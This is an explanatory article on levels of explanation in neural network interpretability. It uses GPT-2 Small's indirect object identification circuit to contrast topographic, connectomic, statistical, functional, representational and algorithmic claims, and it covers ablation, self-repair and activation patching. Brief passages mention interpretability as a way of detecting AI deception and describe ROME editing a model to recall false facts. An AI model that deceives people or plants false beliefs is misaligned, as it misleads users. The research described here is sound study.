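# Six levels of explanation in neural network interpretability: topographic, connectomic, statistical, functional, representational and algorithmic

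## Six different claims about the same network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program does its task well. Engineers design the training process, but they do not choose the methods the network learns, and nobody can identify those methods just by looking at the weights. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work them out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "mechanistic interpretability" only for the branch that examines a network's internal computations and relates them to its behaviour.

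Researchers in this branch report six kinds of findings about a network: which parts a behaviour depends on, how those parts connect, what their activity looks like, what a single part does, what information the network holds at some point, and what procedure its parts carry out together. Each kind is a level of explanation, and the level determines what evidence a claim needs. One short sentence and one small network are enough to show how the six levels differ, once the network's parts have names.

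### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, predicts what comes next in a text. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it tends to continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how. They call the task indirect object identification, because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object of "gave".

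The model is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running total that passes through the network's layers. Every later part of the network reads from the stream and adds its own vector. At any depth, the stream equals the starting vector plus everything the parts so far have added (leaving aside a rescaling step between layers). Barez and colleagues treat this sum as central to the field because it lets researchers ask how much any one part contributed.

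Two kinds of component add to the streams. The first is the attention head, which moves information from one token's stream to another's. GPT-2 Small has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers. At each token, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of that token and every earlier one. The better a token's key matches the query, the more weight that token gets, and the weights add up to one. The head then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, transforms the result and adds it to the current token's stream. Queries and keys determine which tokens a head attends to, while a separate pair of matrices determines what it copies from them, so a head can attend to "Mary" without copying the name.

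The second kind of part is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which works on one token's stream at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, puts each entry through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. The entries of the long list are the layer's neurons. Heads mostly move information between tokens, while MLP layers often transform it or retrieve facts.

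After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final token into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the network assigns that token a higher probability of coming next. For the example sentence, the useful quantity is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Anything that raises both logits equally, such as evidence that the next word is a name, cancels out, so the difference measures only the network's preference between the two names. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 sentences from fifteen templates with random names, places and objects, and found an average logit difference of 3.56. At a difference of exactly 3.56, the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 Small preferred the right name in 99.3% of the sentences.

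### Reading activity and interfering with it

The weights stay the same from one input sentence to the next, but the activations change. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input, including a head's attention weights and the vector the head adds to the stream. To study them, a researcher has to choose which components to single out. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) goes through the usual candidates: a neuron, a head, a whole layer, or a direction in activation space that doesn't line up with any single neuron.

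Directions matter because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. To find better units, researchers train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. It describes the activations at one place in the model as a combination of entries from a large dictionary of directions, then uses that description to approximate the original activations. Its training rewards accuracy and penalises the use of many entries at once, so only a few are active on any given token. Each entry is a feature, and researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. Such a label records a correlation, and showing that the feature affects what the model does takes an intervention. Mueller and colleagues therefore class sparse autoencoders as correlational.

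The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's output with something uninformative. Replacing it with zero is arbitrary, because later parts of the network may rely on the component's average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros and used averages instead. Averaging removes information that varies between sentences, such as the particular name a head is passing on, but keeps information that doesn't, such as the fact that it is passing on a name. They averaged over sentences that each contained three different names, because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which GPT-2 Small may rely on.

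Activation patching is more selective. A researcher runs the network on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt, replacing one component's activation with the saved one, and observes how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. Their example is a sentence about John and Mary. If the second prompt has new names, patching finds where the network stores the names. If it has the same names but a different giver, patching finds where the network stores which person is the indirect object. Patching misses components that respond to neither change, no matter how much the behaviour depends on them.

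What the experiment shows also depends on the direction of copying. Copying activations from the normal prompt into an altered one shows which of them suffice to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way shows which are necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that works only when two others both supply the right signal. Restoring those two one at a time misses both, because neither is enough alone. The second experiment finds them because corrupting either one breaks the behaviour.

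With enough such experiments, a researcher can propose a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that is supposed to account for one behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and measuring how closely what is left reproduces the whole network's behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for their task. In this test, its logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the effect. A weakness of the test is that ablating the rest of the network changes the conditions in which the remaining heads work. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited known circuits, including this one, to make rival versions of equal size. They found that a version that reproduces the model's behaviour less well can score higher on faithfulness. Even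 a sound faithfulness score doesn't show what any of the 26 heads does.

### Six claims about "Mary"

The claims below adapt findings by Wang and colleagues to the example sentence. Head 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Level | What a claim at this level asserts | A claim about the example |
|---|---|---|
| Topographic | Which components a behaviour depends on | The preference for "Mary" depends on head 9.9. |
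| Connectomic | Which components pass information to which others | Head 8.6 passes information to head 9.9 that affects where head 9.9 looks. |
| Statistical | How a component's activations are distributed over a stated body of data | Over sentences generated from the fifteen templates, head 9.9 and two heads like it give the indirect object 59% of their attention on average. |
| Functional | What transformation one component performs on its input | Head 9.9 raises the logit of whichever name it looks at. |
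| Representational | What information is encoded, where and in what format | What head 8.6 writes at the final "to" encodes the position of the first "John". |
| Algorithmic | What step-by-step procedure the components carry out together | The network finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. |

Some lines of the table could be true and others false, though if all are true they form a single account. Suppose ablating head 9.9 shrinks the logit difference. The head may have been raising the logit for "Mary" or lowering the one for "John", and the effect on the difference is the same either way. To find out which, Wang and colleagues needed another experiment. They took the residual stream at a name, passed it through the head's copying matrices as though the head were attending only to that name, and checked whether the name was among the five highest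 logits. For head 9.9 and the two heads like it, the name was there more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The functional claim can also be true when the topographic one is doubtful. When the same researchers ablated all three of these heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. So a head may copy names very reliably even if removing it barely affects the network's performance.

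The 59% in the statistical line is an average over one set of artificial sentences, so it may not hold for newspaper prose. It would also be the same if the heads attended to "Mary" but had no effect on the model's output.

Similarly, the connectomic claim about wiring could be right and the representational claim about content wrong, if head 8.6 influenced head 9.9 by sending information about which name to avoid instead of which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues had to build sentences in which the two kinds of information conflicted to find that this head and three others send both, and that position has the greater effect. A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a variable out of activations, might recover the position of the first "John" from a place where no later component uses it.

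The algorithmic claim could be wrong even if someone has identified the right heads and connections. The network could arrive at "Mary" by discarding the repeated name, or by working out from the grammar who is giving the drink and naming the other person. Both procedures succeed on the example, and they disagree only on unusual sentences, such as one that mentions Mary twice as well.

### Where the six-way division comes from

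The six levels come from Mechanistic Validity, a website that sets out a framework for judging claims about circuits. Its pages are dated May 2026 and list no author. The framework sorts existing measurement methods, such as ablation and activation patching, by which part of a claim each can support, and adds no new ones. It starts from the three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 and splits the lowest into four. The site counts seven levels in total because it keeps Marr's top level, the computational, which concerns what problem a system solves and why that is the right problem to solve.

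The site separates these levels because, by its account, papers in the field establish which components are active and then write as though they had established what the model computes. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* calls this "level inflation" and describes it as the most common misuse of interpretability evidence. The phrase "L9H9 is a name-mover" (L9H9 is another way of writing head 9.9) shows how easily it happens. Mechanistic Validity's *Interpretive Validity* finds three claims in the phrase: that the head's activations affect the behaviour, that the head performs the copying step of a procedure, and that its function is to identify and copy indirect objects. An ablation supports the first, but a reader who sees only the label will probably assume all three.

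Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* describes a bottleneck that shows why an ablation can establish only that a component is necessary. If many computations route through one component, removing it damages all of them, although it carries out none in particular. A researcher relying on necessity alone could conclude that the component produces whatever behaviour they were testing. The site does not tie each method to a level. Activation patching, for example, is not in itself a topographic or algorithmic test, because the level depends on the claim a researcher makes with the result. A failed replication may therefore not contradict the original finding if the second team tested a different claim under the same name.

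The site gives no count to show that level inflation is the most common fault, and the paper behind the example is a mixed case. Wang and colleagues say that the heads they studied implement an algorithm. They also tested separately what several of the heads do, and they list checks they didn't have time for, including some needed to confirm how the network detects that a name has occurred before. Some parts of their account have more evidence than others, which a single phrase such as "the circuit for indirect object identification" tends to hide.

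Other researchers have made related complaints. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four current uses of the word "mechanistic". The strictest requires a claim about causes, a looser one covers any study of a model's internals, and the other two refer to communities of researchers more than to methods, so calling a paper "mechanistic" tells a reader little about what it has shown. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes a similar point about "feature" and "circuit", which can mean different quantities in different papers, and uses a standard hierarchy of causal questions to identify mismatches between claims and evidence. *Position* (2026) calls on researchers to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, and audits ten papers, including Wang and colleagues'. None of this work depends on the six levels, and it makes the general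 worry more credible than one anonymous website could.

This particular scheme is less well supported than the worry behind it. The site's taxonomy page also lists seven levels, but it replaces the four subdivisions of Marr's lowest level with one undivided level and three new ones, called architectural, structural and transportable. The page on name-movers uses only Marr's three levels. Several figures in the site's worked examples have no source. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an audit of the 26-head circuit, finds the evidence adequate for an algorithmic claim in one passage but finds no valid evidence at that level in a later one.

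## Marr's three levels and how the lowest was divided

When Marr (1982) wrote *Vision*, neuroscientists could record from single cells and programmers could write software that interpreted simple drawings, but he thought neither group had explained how anyone sees. He believed both lacked an analysis of the task of seeing that did not depend on the cells or code performing it. Marr and Tomaso Poggio had begun to publish this idea in 1977. In *Vision*, Marr used a supermarket cash register to show what such an analysis adds.

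### One function, two procedures, several devices

The computational level covers what a device does and why. A cash register adds, and Marr explains why by appealing to how people expect shopping to work. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and shouldn't change the price of anything else. The total shouldn't depend on the order of the goods, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. Multiplication breaks the first of these rules, because an item priced at zero would make the whole basket free. Marr calls it a theorem that the rules define addition, which is a little too strong. A register could also obey them all by cubing each price, adding the cubes and taking the cube root, and it would then charge £1.26 for two £1 loaves. Still, the example shows that Marr wants this level to explain, from the task, why a device computes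 one function instead of another.

The middle level is representation and algorithm. The register needs a notation for numbers and a procedure that works on that notation. To add 37 and 25 in Arabic numerals, a clerk adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2, carries 1, and adds it to 3 and 2 to get 6, which gives 62. In Roman numerals, the clerk pools the letters of XXXVII and XXV to get five Xs, two Vs and two Is, then exchanges the Xs for an L and the Vs for an X, which gives LXII, or 62. The two procedures compute the same function, but the first cannot run on Roman numerals because they have no columns to carry between. Marr adds that every notation makes some facts easy to see and others hard to see. For example, powers of ten are easy to see in decimal and powers of two in binary.

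The implementation level is the physical device that runs the procedure. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as the register's transistors. Marr also gives the example of a computer that two engineers built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, which plays noughts and crosses using a standard procedure that cannot lose.

A description at one level narrows the choice at the level below without settling it. If we know that the register adds, we can rule out any procedure that gets sums wrong, but both of the clerk's procedures remain possible. If we also know that it carries digits, the work could still be done with a pencil or with transistors. The lower level also limits the choice above it. A brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as cells, so it suits procedures that do many things at once. In his own research, Marr found that one computational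 theory could support more than one algorithm. He and Poggio proposed two for matching the images from the left and right eyes, and experiments on human perception counted against the first and favoured the second.

Marr urged extreme caution in inferring algorithms from recordings of cells, and advised researchers to start from the top level. Studying perception through neurons alone, he wrote, is like studying bird flight through feathers alone. Research on neural network circuits mostly starts from the parts anyway, though with far better access to them than Marr had to cells. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) treats implementation as a causal relation between a simple model and a complex system. It opens by imagining a brain that scientists could record from and alter without limit. Researchers can already do this with GPT-2 Small, but many of the authors the paper cites, including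 Marr, expected that explanation would still be a long way off even with such access.

### Why the computational level stands above the six

The six levels all concern a network's interior, but a computational claim also depends on the world outside it. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The non-redundant contributions of Marr's three levels of analysis*, describe the computational perspective as an understanding of how a mechanism works in its broader environment. Mechanistic Validity's *Computational Mode* requires a function stated exactly enough to tabulate, an argument that it is the right function, and evidence that the system's errors fall where the problem itself is ambiguous.

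Calling the "Mary" behaviour "indirect object identification" names a function without explaining why the network computes it. Part of the reason is that people rarely write that John gave a drink to John, so a network predicts text better if it rules out the giver. An explanation as complete as Marr's account of the cash register would also have to show that finding the recipient is a problem separable from the larger one of working out who is who in a text.

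Researchers can also support a computational claim without examining the network's interior. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes work by McCoy and colleagues that began from the training objective. A system that learned by predicting text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even if frequency is irrelevant to the task. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in writing. The result doesn't show which components do the counting. It also concerns the objective of the whole network, which doesn't reveal the smaller problems the network breaks that objective into, and a circuit usually solves one of those smaller problems.

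### Where the finer levels come from

The six-level scheme divides Marr's lowest level into the topographic, connectomic, statistical and functional levels. It also splits his middle level into separate levels for representation and algorithm. Most of the distinctions the scheme relies on come from work on minds and brains.

In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished what a mind represents from its functional architecture, the fixed machinery on which its procedures run. The LibreTexts chapter *Levelling the Field* gives architecture its own level between algorithm and implementation, and Ku and colleagues mention similar proposals by Allen Newell and John Anderson. The six-level scheme has a separate level for representation but none for architecture. A researcher using it can claim that head 8.6 writes the position of the first "John" without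 claiming to know what the network does with that information.

The topographic and functional levels reflect a distinction that William Bechtel and Robert Richardson drew in *Discovering Complexity* between decomposition, which breaks a system into parts, and localization, which assigns functions to those parts. Zednik, in *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, describes localization as matching the steps of an algorithm to the activity of particular structures. Either task can fail, since several parts may share one function, or parts may interact so strongly that none has a stable function, as when other attention heads compensate for the loss of three that copy names. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe a case in which this strategy worked. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could mistake an apple for a phone if the apple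 had a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake.

The connectomic level comes from Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Craver holds that explaining a mechanism means identifying its entities, their activities and their organization. Entities correspond roughly to topographic claims and activities to functional ones, while organization includes the wiring. None of the three is enough by itself. For example, biologists have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but as He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note, the map alone did not explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour.

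The algorithmic level draws most on David Kaplan and Craver's 2011 requirement of "model-to-mechanism mapping" (3M). *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) quotes it in full. A model explains a phenomenon when its variables correspond to components, activities or organizational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between its variables correspond to causal relations among the components. A short program that discards the repeated name and prints the other would predict GPT-2 Small's answers very well. Under 3M, it explains them only if something in the network corresponds to "the repeated name" and affects the output as it does in the program.

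It is less clear how much of a model has to correspond. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), 3M requires correspondence for "some or all" of the variables, so a partly mapped algorithm could count as an explanation. Cao and Yamins report complaints that computational models fit the requirement badly. In their revision, the model must be complete enough to run and reproduce the behaviour, and researchers should map it to a brain by the same principles they use to map one individual's brain to another's.

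None of these works includes a statistical level. A summary of how often head 9.9 attends to "Mary" does not show what the head causes, so under 3M it counts as a description rather than an explanation. Calling this a level of explanation is generous, but the category is useful because papers report so many findings of this type.

### Levels depend on the choice of parts

McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, argues that Marr's step from one level to the next conflates two changes. One is a change of grain, in which a part is divided into several smaller parts. The other is a change of context, in which a part is described by itself rather than by its role in the whole. The context can change while the grain stays the same. In a carburettor, for example, the same air valve is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. McClamrock concludes that researchers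 have to study a system to discover how many levels of organization it has, and that they can ask Marr's three questions at each one. The blog post *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels* makes the same point about computers, where one can ask what a processor, a memory register or a logic gate computes, and how.

Bechtel and Shagrir defend Marr by replying that his levels are levels of analysis, not levels of organization with wholes above and parts below. This answers the complaint about counting, but the six-level scheme still has a practical problem. The same fact can change level when the components change size, so a level means little until the researcher has said what the components are. If the components are heads, then "head 9.9 raises the logit of the name it attends to" is a functional claim. Inside the head, the computation with queries, keys and values is a procedure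 of several steps. At a larger scale, the whole 26-head circuit could be one component in an account of how the model writes a story.

The valve raises a separate difficulty for functional claims, because "function" can mean either the transformation a component performs or the role it plays in a larger system. Head 9.9 may copy names in many kinds of text, but it helps to choose a recipient only in sentences that have one. The philosopher Robert Cummins's account of functions concerns the role.

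Researchers also have no agreed way to choose the parts. Sparse autoencoders can divide one model's activations into a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on how the researcher sets them up. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions whether one of these divisions must be the true one, and suggests that the best choice depends on the researcher's aim, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. The findings are still not arbitrary, because once a researcher has chosen heads as the components, the effect of ablating head 9.9 on the output doesn't depend on why they chose heads.

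### Is an attention head hardware?

Marr's lowest level is physical, but an attention head is a set of mathematical operations, and the same weights can run on a laptop or in a data centre. Taken literally, his definition would make the chips the implementation and put every head in the level above. Interpretability researchers seldom use "implementation" that way. Ku and colleagues, for example, put artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level.

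McClamrock helps make sense of this usage by noting that the basic steps of one program can run on another program instead of directly on hardware, as a Lisp program runs on machine code. Fuentes, in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, similarly argues that some mechanistic explanations divide a system into generalized components instead of concrete physical ones. On this view, an attention head is part of the implementation of the name-choosing procedure, and the chips implement the head.

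A head is also part of the architecture, but only in some respects. Kästner and Crook distinguish what programmers specify before training, such as the number of layers and the possible connections, from the structure that emerges during training. All heads in GPT-2 Small compare queries with keys because OpenAI designed them to, which is architecture in Pylyshyn's sense, whereas head 9.9 copies names because training gave it particular weights. The distinction matters for connectomic claims. Head 8.6 can pass information to head 9.9 but cannot receive any from it, because information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The designers fixed that direction before training, so the network learned only how to use the connection.

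A more serious problem is that some behaviours may have no description at a level between the task and the weights. Ku and colleagues say that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, and cite advocates of neural network models who argue that many aspects of human behaviour may have no functional explanation. If the same is true of a language model, any description of its procedure may be only roughly accurate, or accurate only for the sentences someone tested.

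### Other ways to sort the findings

Marr's levels remain a common starting point for work on language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) roughly sorts research on explaining AI by these levels, and He et al. apply all three to both brains and artificial networks. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, focus on the middle level and divide it into semantic interpretation, the study of what a model represents, and algorithmic interpretation, the study of what operations it performs on those representations. The following applies these definitions and examples to three of the claims about "Mary".

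| Claim | Six levels | He and colleagues | Davies and Khakzar | Ku and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The preference for "Mary" depends on head 9.9. | Topographic | Implementation | Algorithmic interpretation | Implementation |
| Head 8.6 writes the position of the first "John". | Representational | Implementation | Semantic interpretation | Implementation |
| The network discards the repeated name and outputs the other. | Algorithmic | Algorithm and representation | Algorithmic interpretation | Algorithmic |

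Disagreement is widest in the middle row. He and colleagues give a similar claim, that a set of neurons encodes whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, as an example of implementation, although their middle level has "representation" in its name. A reader can't tell from the word "implementational" alone whether a paper has found where something happens or what information is there.

Each scheme also makes a distinction that the six levels don't. He et al. separate the study of behaviour from the study of what produces it. On deception, they would first ask what counts as a lie for an AI system and what leads the model to tell one, and only then how the model represents the truth and which components are involved. They consider questions about behaviour neglected in interpretability, and none of the six levels covers them.

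Davies and Khakzar emphasize the distinction between a trained network and the process that trained it. Some earlier work placed the learning algorithm at Marr's algorithmic level and the network's architecture at the implementation level, which describes how engineers make a network but not the methods it learns. They argue that applying Marr's levels to the trained network without interpreting it is no better, because its representations are then just lists of numbers and its algorithm is the complete calculation from input to output. They also define semantic interpretation as the study of what a model represents and uses, whereas a representational claim does not require the network to use the information.

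Ku and colleagues divide implementation by the strength of the evidence, separating correlations from interventions. In the six-level scheme, a representational claim based on a probe can belong to the same level as one based on an experiment that changed the model's behaviour. Ku and colleagues also treat behaviour as evidence about algorithms. Models that take both images and text easily find an object that differs from everything around it, but when the target is defined by a combination of features, such as colour and shape, they do worse as the number of distractors grows. People show the same pattern, and Ku and colleagues take this as a sign that the models process many items at once, which is a claim about the models' procedure that doesn't identify any components.

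*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper at ICML 2026 (a machine learning conference), replaces the single list with four axes: level of organization, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalization. Separating the first two is close to what McClamrock recommended. The paper uses the axes to map research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and on grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples begins to handle new ones correctly after much more training. An explanation of grokking must include when a mechanism forms, but the six levels do not cover timing or how widely a claim applies. "Head 9.9 copies names" and "language models of this size develop heads that copy names" are both functional claims, but one experiment on GPT-2 Small could support the first, while the second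 requires evidence from many separately trained networks.

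## Topographic claims: which parts a behaviour depends on

A topographic claim names a set of components that a behaviour depends on, and Mechanistic Validity's *Implementational Mode* gives two conditions for it. Ablating each component in the set must change the behaviour by more than a threshold the researcher chooses, and ablating comparable components outside it, such as other heads in the same layer, must change the behaviour very little. Strong activation alone does not qualify a component. According to the page, researchers should also use at least two kinds of ablation and name their search procedure, because different procedures can return different sets.

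The size of the set matters too. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) looked for circuits that make code-writing models prefer the syntax of one programming language. Only 1 of 15 circuits passed the paper's specificity test when circuits could have 12 components, but 6 of 15 passed when they could have 40.

Neuroscientists use "topographic" for an orderly spatial map, as in the visual cortex, where neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the field of view. The attention heads in a layer have no such order, because renumbering them and moving their weights to match would not change the network's outputs.

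### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Ablating a component tests whether it is necessary. Ablating everything else, or restoring the component in a corrupted run, tests whether it is sufficient.

Specificity can mean either the condition above, that ablating similar components has little effect on the behaviour, or that ablating this component has little effect on other behaviours. Checking other behaviours guards against mistaking a bottleneck that many behaviours depend on for a part devoted to one.

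*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) combines several of these checks. It edits a value that a model keeps in its activations and updates step by step, then looks for the connection that carries the edit forward. In one task, ablating a single attention connection removed 94% of the edit's effect. Ablating matched connections left the effect in place, and restoring the original connection brought it back. In a similar task, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, and removing 68.7% of it required ablating four connections.

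### Two parts that cover for each other

Suppose two components, A and B, each output 3, and a behaviour's score is the larger of the two outputs. A third component, C, does not affect the score. Ablation sets a component's output to zero.

| Ablated | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0 |
| A and C | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 3 |

Ablating A or B alone gives the same result as ablating C. Either A or B is sufficient, so neither is necessary, but the network needs at least one of them. The two conditions above miss such redundant parts because they exclude both A and B from the set. A researcher could claim that the behaviour depends on the pair, or that it depends on B once A is removed. Checking such claims takes a lot of computation because GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

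If B outputs 2.5 instead of 3, ablating A lowers the score by 0.5. A researcher might conclude that A contributes a sixth of the behaviour, even though the intact network's score comes entirely from A. Ablating B would still give the same result as ablating C.

### Self-repair

When part of a transformer is ablated, other components often make up for some of the lost performance, as they did when Wang and colleagues ablated three name-copying heads. Researchers call this self-repair.

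Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, review the early reports of self-repair. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues described later layers compensating for earlier ones in Chinchilla 7B, which they called the Hydra effect. McDougall and colleagues found an attention head in GPT-2 Small that suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict, so an ablation that weakens the prediction also weakens the suppression. In 2024 Rushing and Nanda traced part of self-repair to the rescaling step between layers and part to a few neurons that normally oppose an earlier head. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

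Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the same three name-copying heads, which lowered the logit difference on their prompts by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had identified compensated for much of the loss. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. When the researchers removed the three heads but held the backups at their normal outputs, so that they could not compensate, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

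To find backups, Gong and colleagues ablate each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based only on the intact model and 50% by chance. They also prove that no score computed for each component from the intact model can always distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component, which is the problem with B and C. Their method requires a known set of heads to remove first. It also performed less well in twelve further cases, where its ranking agreed with measured repair eleven times but the average correlation was only 0.12.

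"Backup" suggests a part that switches on when another fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing switches on. They had four models judge statements true or false, and in each found one or two neurons that carry a little over half of the preference for the right verdict. They then altered those core neurons by degrees and measured how much other parts of the network contributed. They describe each degree by a number λ, which is 1 when a core neuron has its normal value, −1 when it has its value for a matching statement with the opposite verdict, and 0 halfway between. Between −1 and 1, most contributions followed a straight line:

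contribution = a + γλ

A part with a = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the normal model, so it opposes the right verdict. It contributes 1 at λ = 0 and 4 at λ = −1. An experimenter who compared only the normal model with an ablated one would think the part had begun compensating for the ablation, although it had followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call parts with a negative γ counterweights. Of the 81 parts they could test, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights.

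They present this as the only explanation of self-repair, but their evidence is too narrow to show that. They tested the four models on one task and chose parts whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. They also tried GPT-2 Small's name task, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line. Gong and colleagues' figures do support part of the account, since the eight backups already added 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model and added 1.68 after the removal. Whichever mechanism is more common, a small effect from one ablation is poor evidence that a component is unimportant.

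### What to put in place of an ablated component

A researcher can replace a component's value with zero, with its average, or with its value on another input, which is called resampling. The λ scale helps explain why these three replacements can give different results. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement, 4 on the matching false one and 5.5 on average over the data. For the true statement, λ is then the replacement value minus 5. Suppose also that the preference for the right verdict falls by 1 logit for each drop of 1 in λ.

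| Replacement | Value | λ | Drop in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Resampled from the false statement | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| Zero | 0 | −5 | 6 |

With a threshold of 1 logit, this neuron belongs in the set under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. Resampling its activation from another true statement on which it is also 6 would have no effect. Zero is far outside the neuron's usual range. Ahmad and colleagues found that responses level off beyond λ = −1, so the last figure in the table is an extrapolation that a real network might not match.

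Using two kinds of ablation, as *Implementational Mode* requires, would reveal this disagreement but not redundancy, because B compensates for A whatever value replaces A's output.

### How certain an effect is

A measured effect is an average over a sample of prompts, and researchers often report it without a margin of error. Asiaee (2026) describes how to add one in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers and chooses a score between 0 and 1. For activation patching, the score can be the share of the lost behaviour that the patch recovers. If the logit difference is 3 on the normal prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 2 after patching, the recovery is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1), or 0.75.

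If the researcher fixes the number of runs, n, in advance, a standard bound puts the true average within √(ln 40 / 2n) of the measured one with 95% confidence, which is 0.03 for 2,000 runs. The guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good, because each check adds another chance of a misleading result. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which hold at every stopping point at once. The simplest version widens the margin at 2,000 runs to 0.07. A second version adapts to how much the scores vary, and reduced the margin to about 0.005 in Asiaee's tests on GPT-2 Small.

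Searching many components creates a similar problem, because the largest effect among 144 heads is probably partly due to chance. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error among the heads, which widens the fixed-size margin from 0.03 to about 0.047.

On the name task, restoring three name-copying heads in corrupted runs recovered 96% of the behaviour, and 110 runs were enough to establish a recovery of at least 90%. But Gong and colleagues found that removing three such heads from the intact model reduced the behaviour by only 11%. Like A in the example, these heads are nearly sufficient for the behaviour but barely necessary for it.

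A narrow margin applies only to the interventions the researcher chose. Asiaee also compressed a network that reads handwritten digits by keeping half of one layer's units, then swapped activations between images in both versions. The two versions agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. The method also cannot establish that a score measures what the researcher wants to know.

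### Finding a fact and changing it

Knowing where a model stores a fact should help in changing it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) searched for where facts are stored using causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually makes the answer wrong. In this corrupted run, they restored one normal activation at a time and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

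Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject as the model reads the end of its name.

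They tested this with an editing method, ROME, which treats one matrix in an MLP layer as a lookup table. ROME changes the matrix so that the subject's vector retrieves a new, false fact, while disturbing other entries as little as possible. On average across facts, edits carried over best to reworded prompts when made in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, which the researchers took as confirmation.

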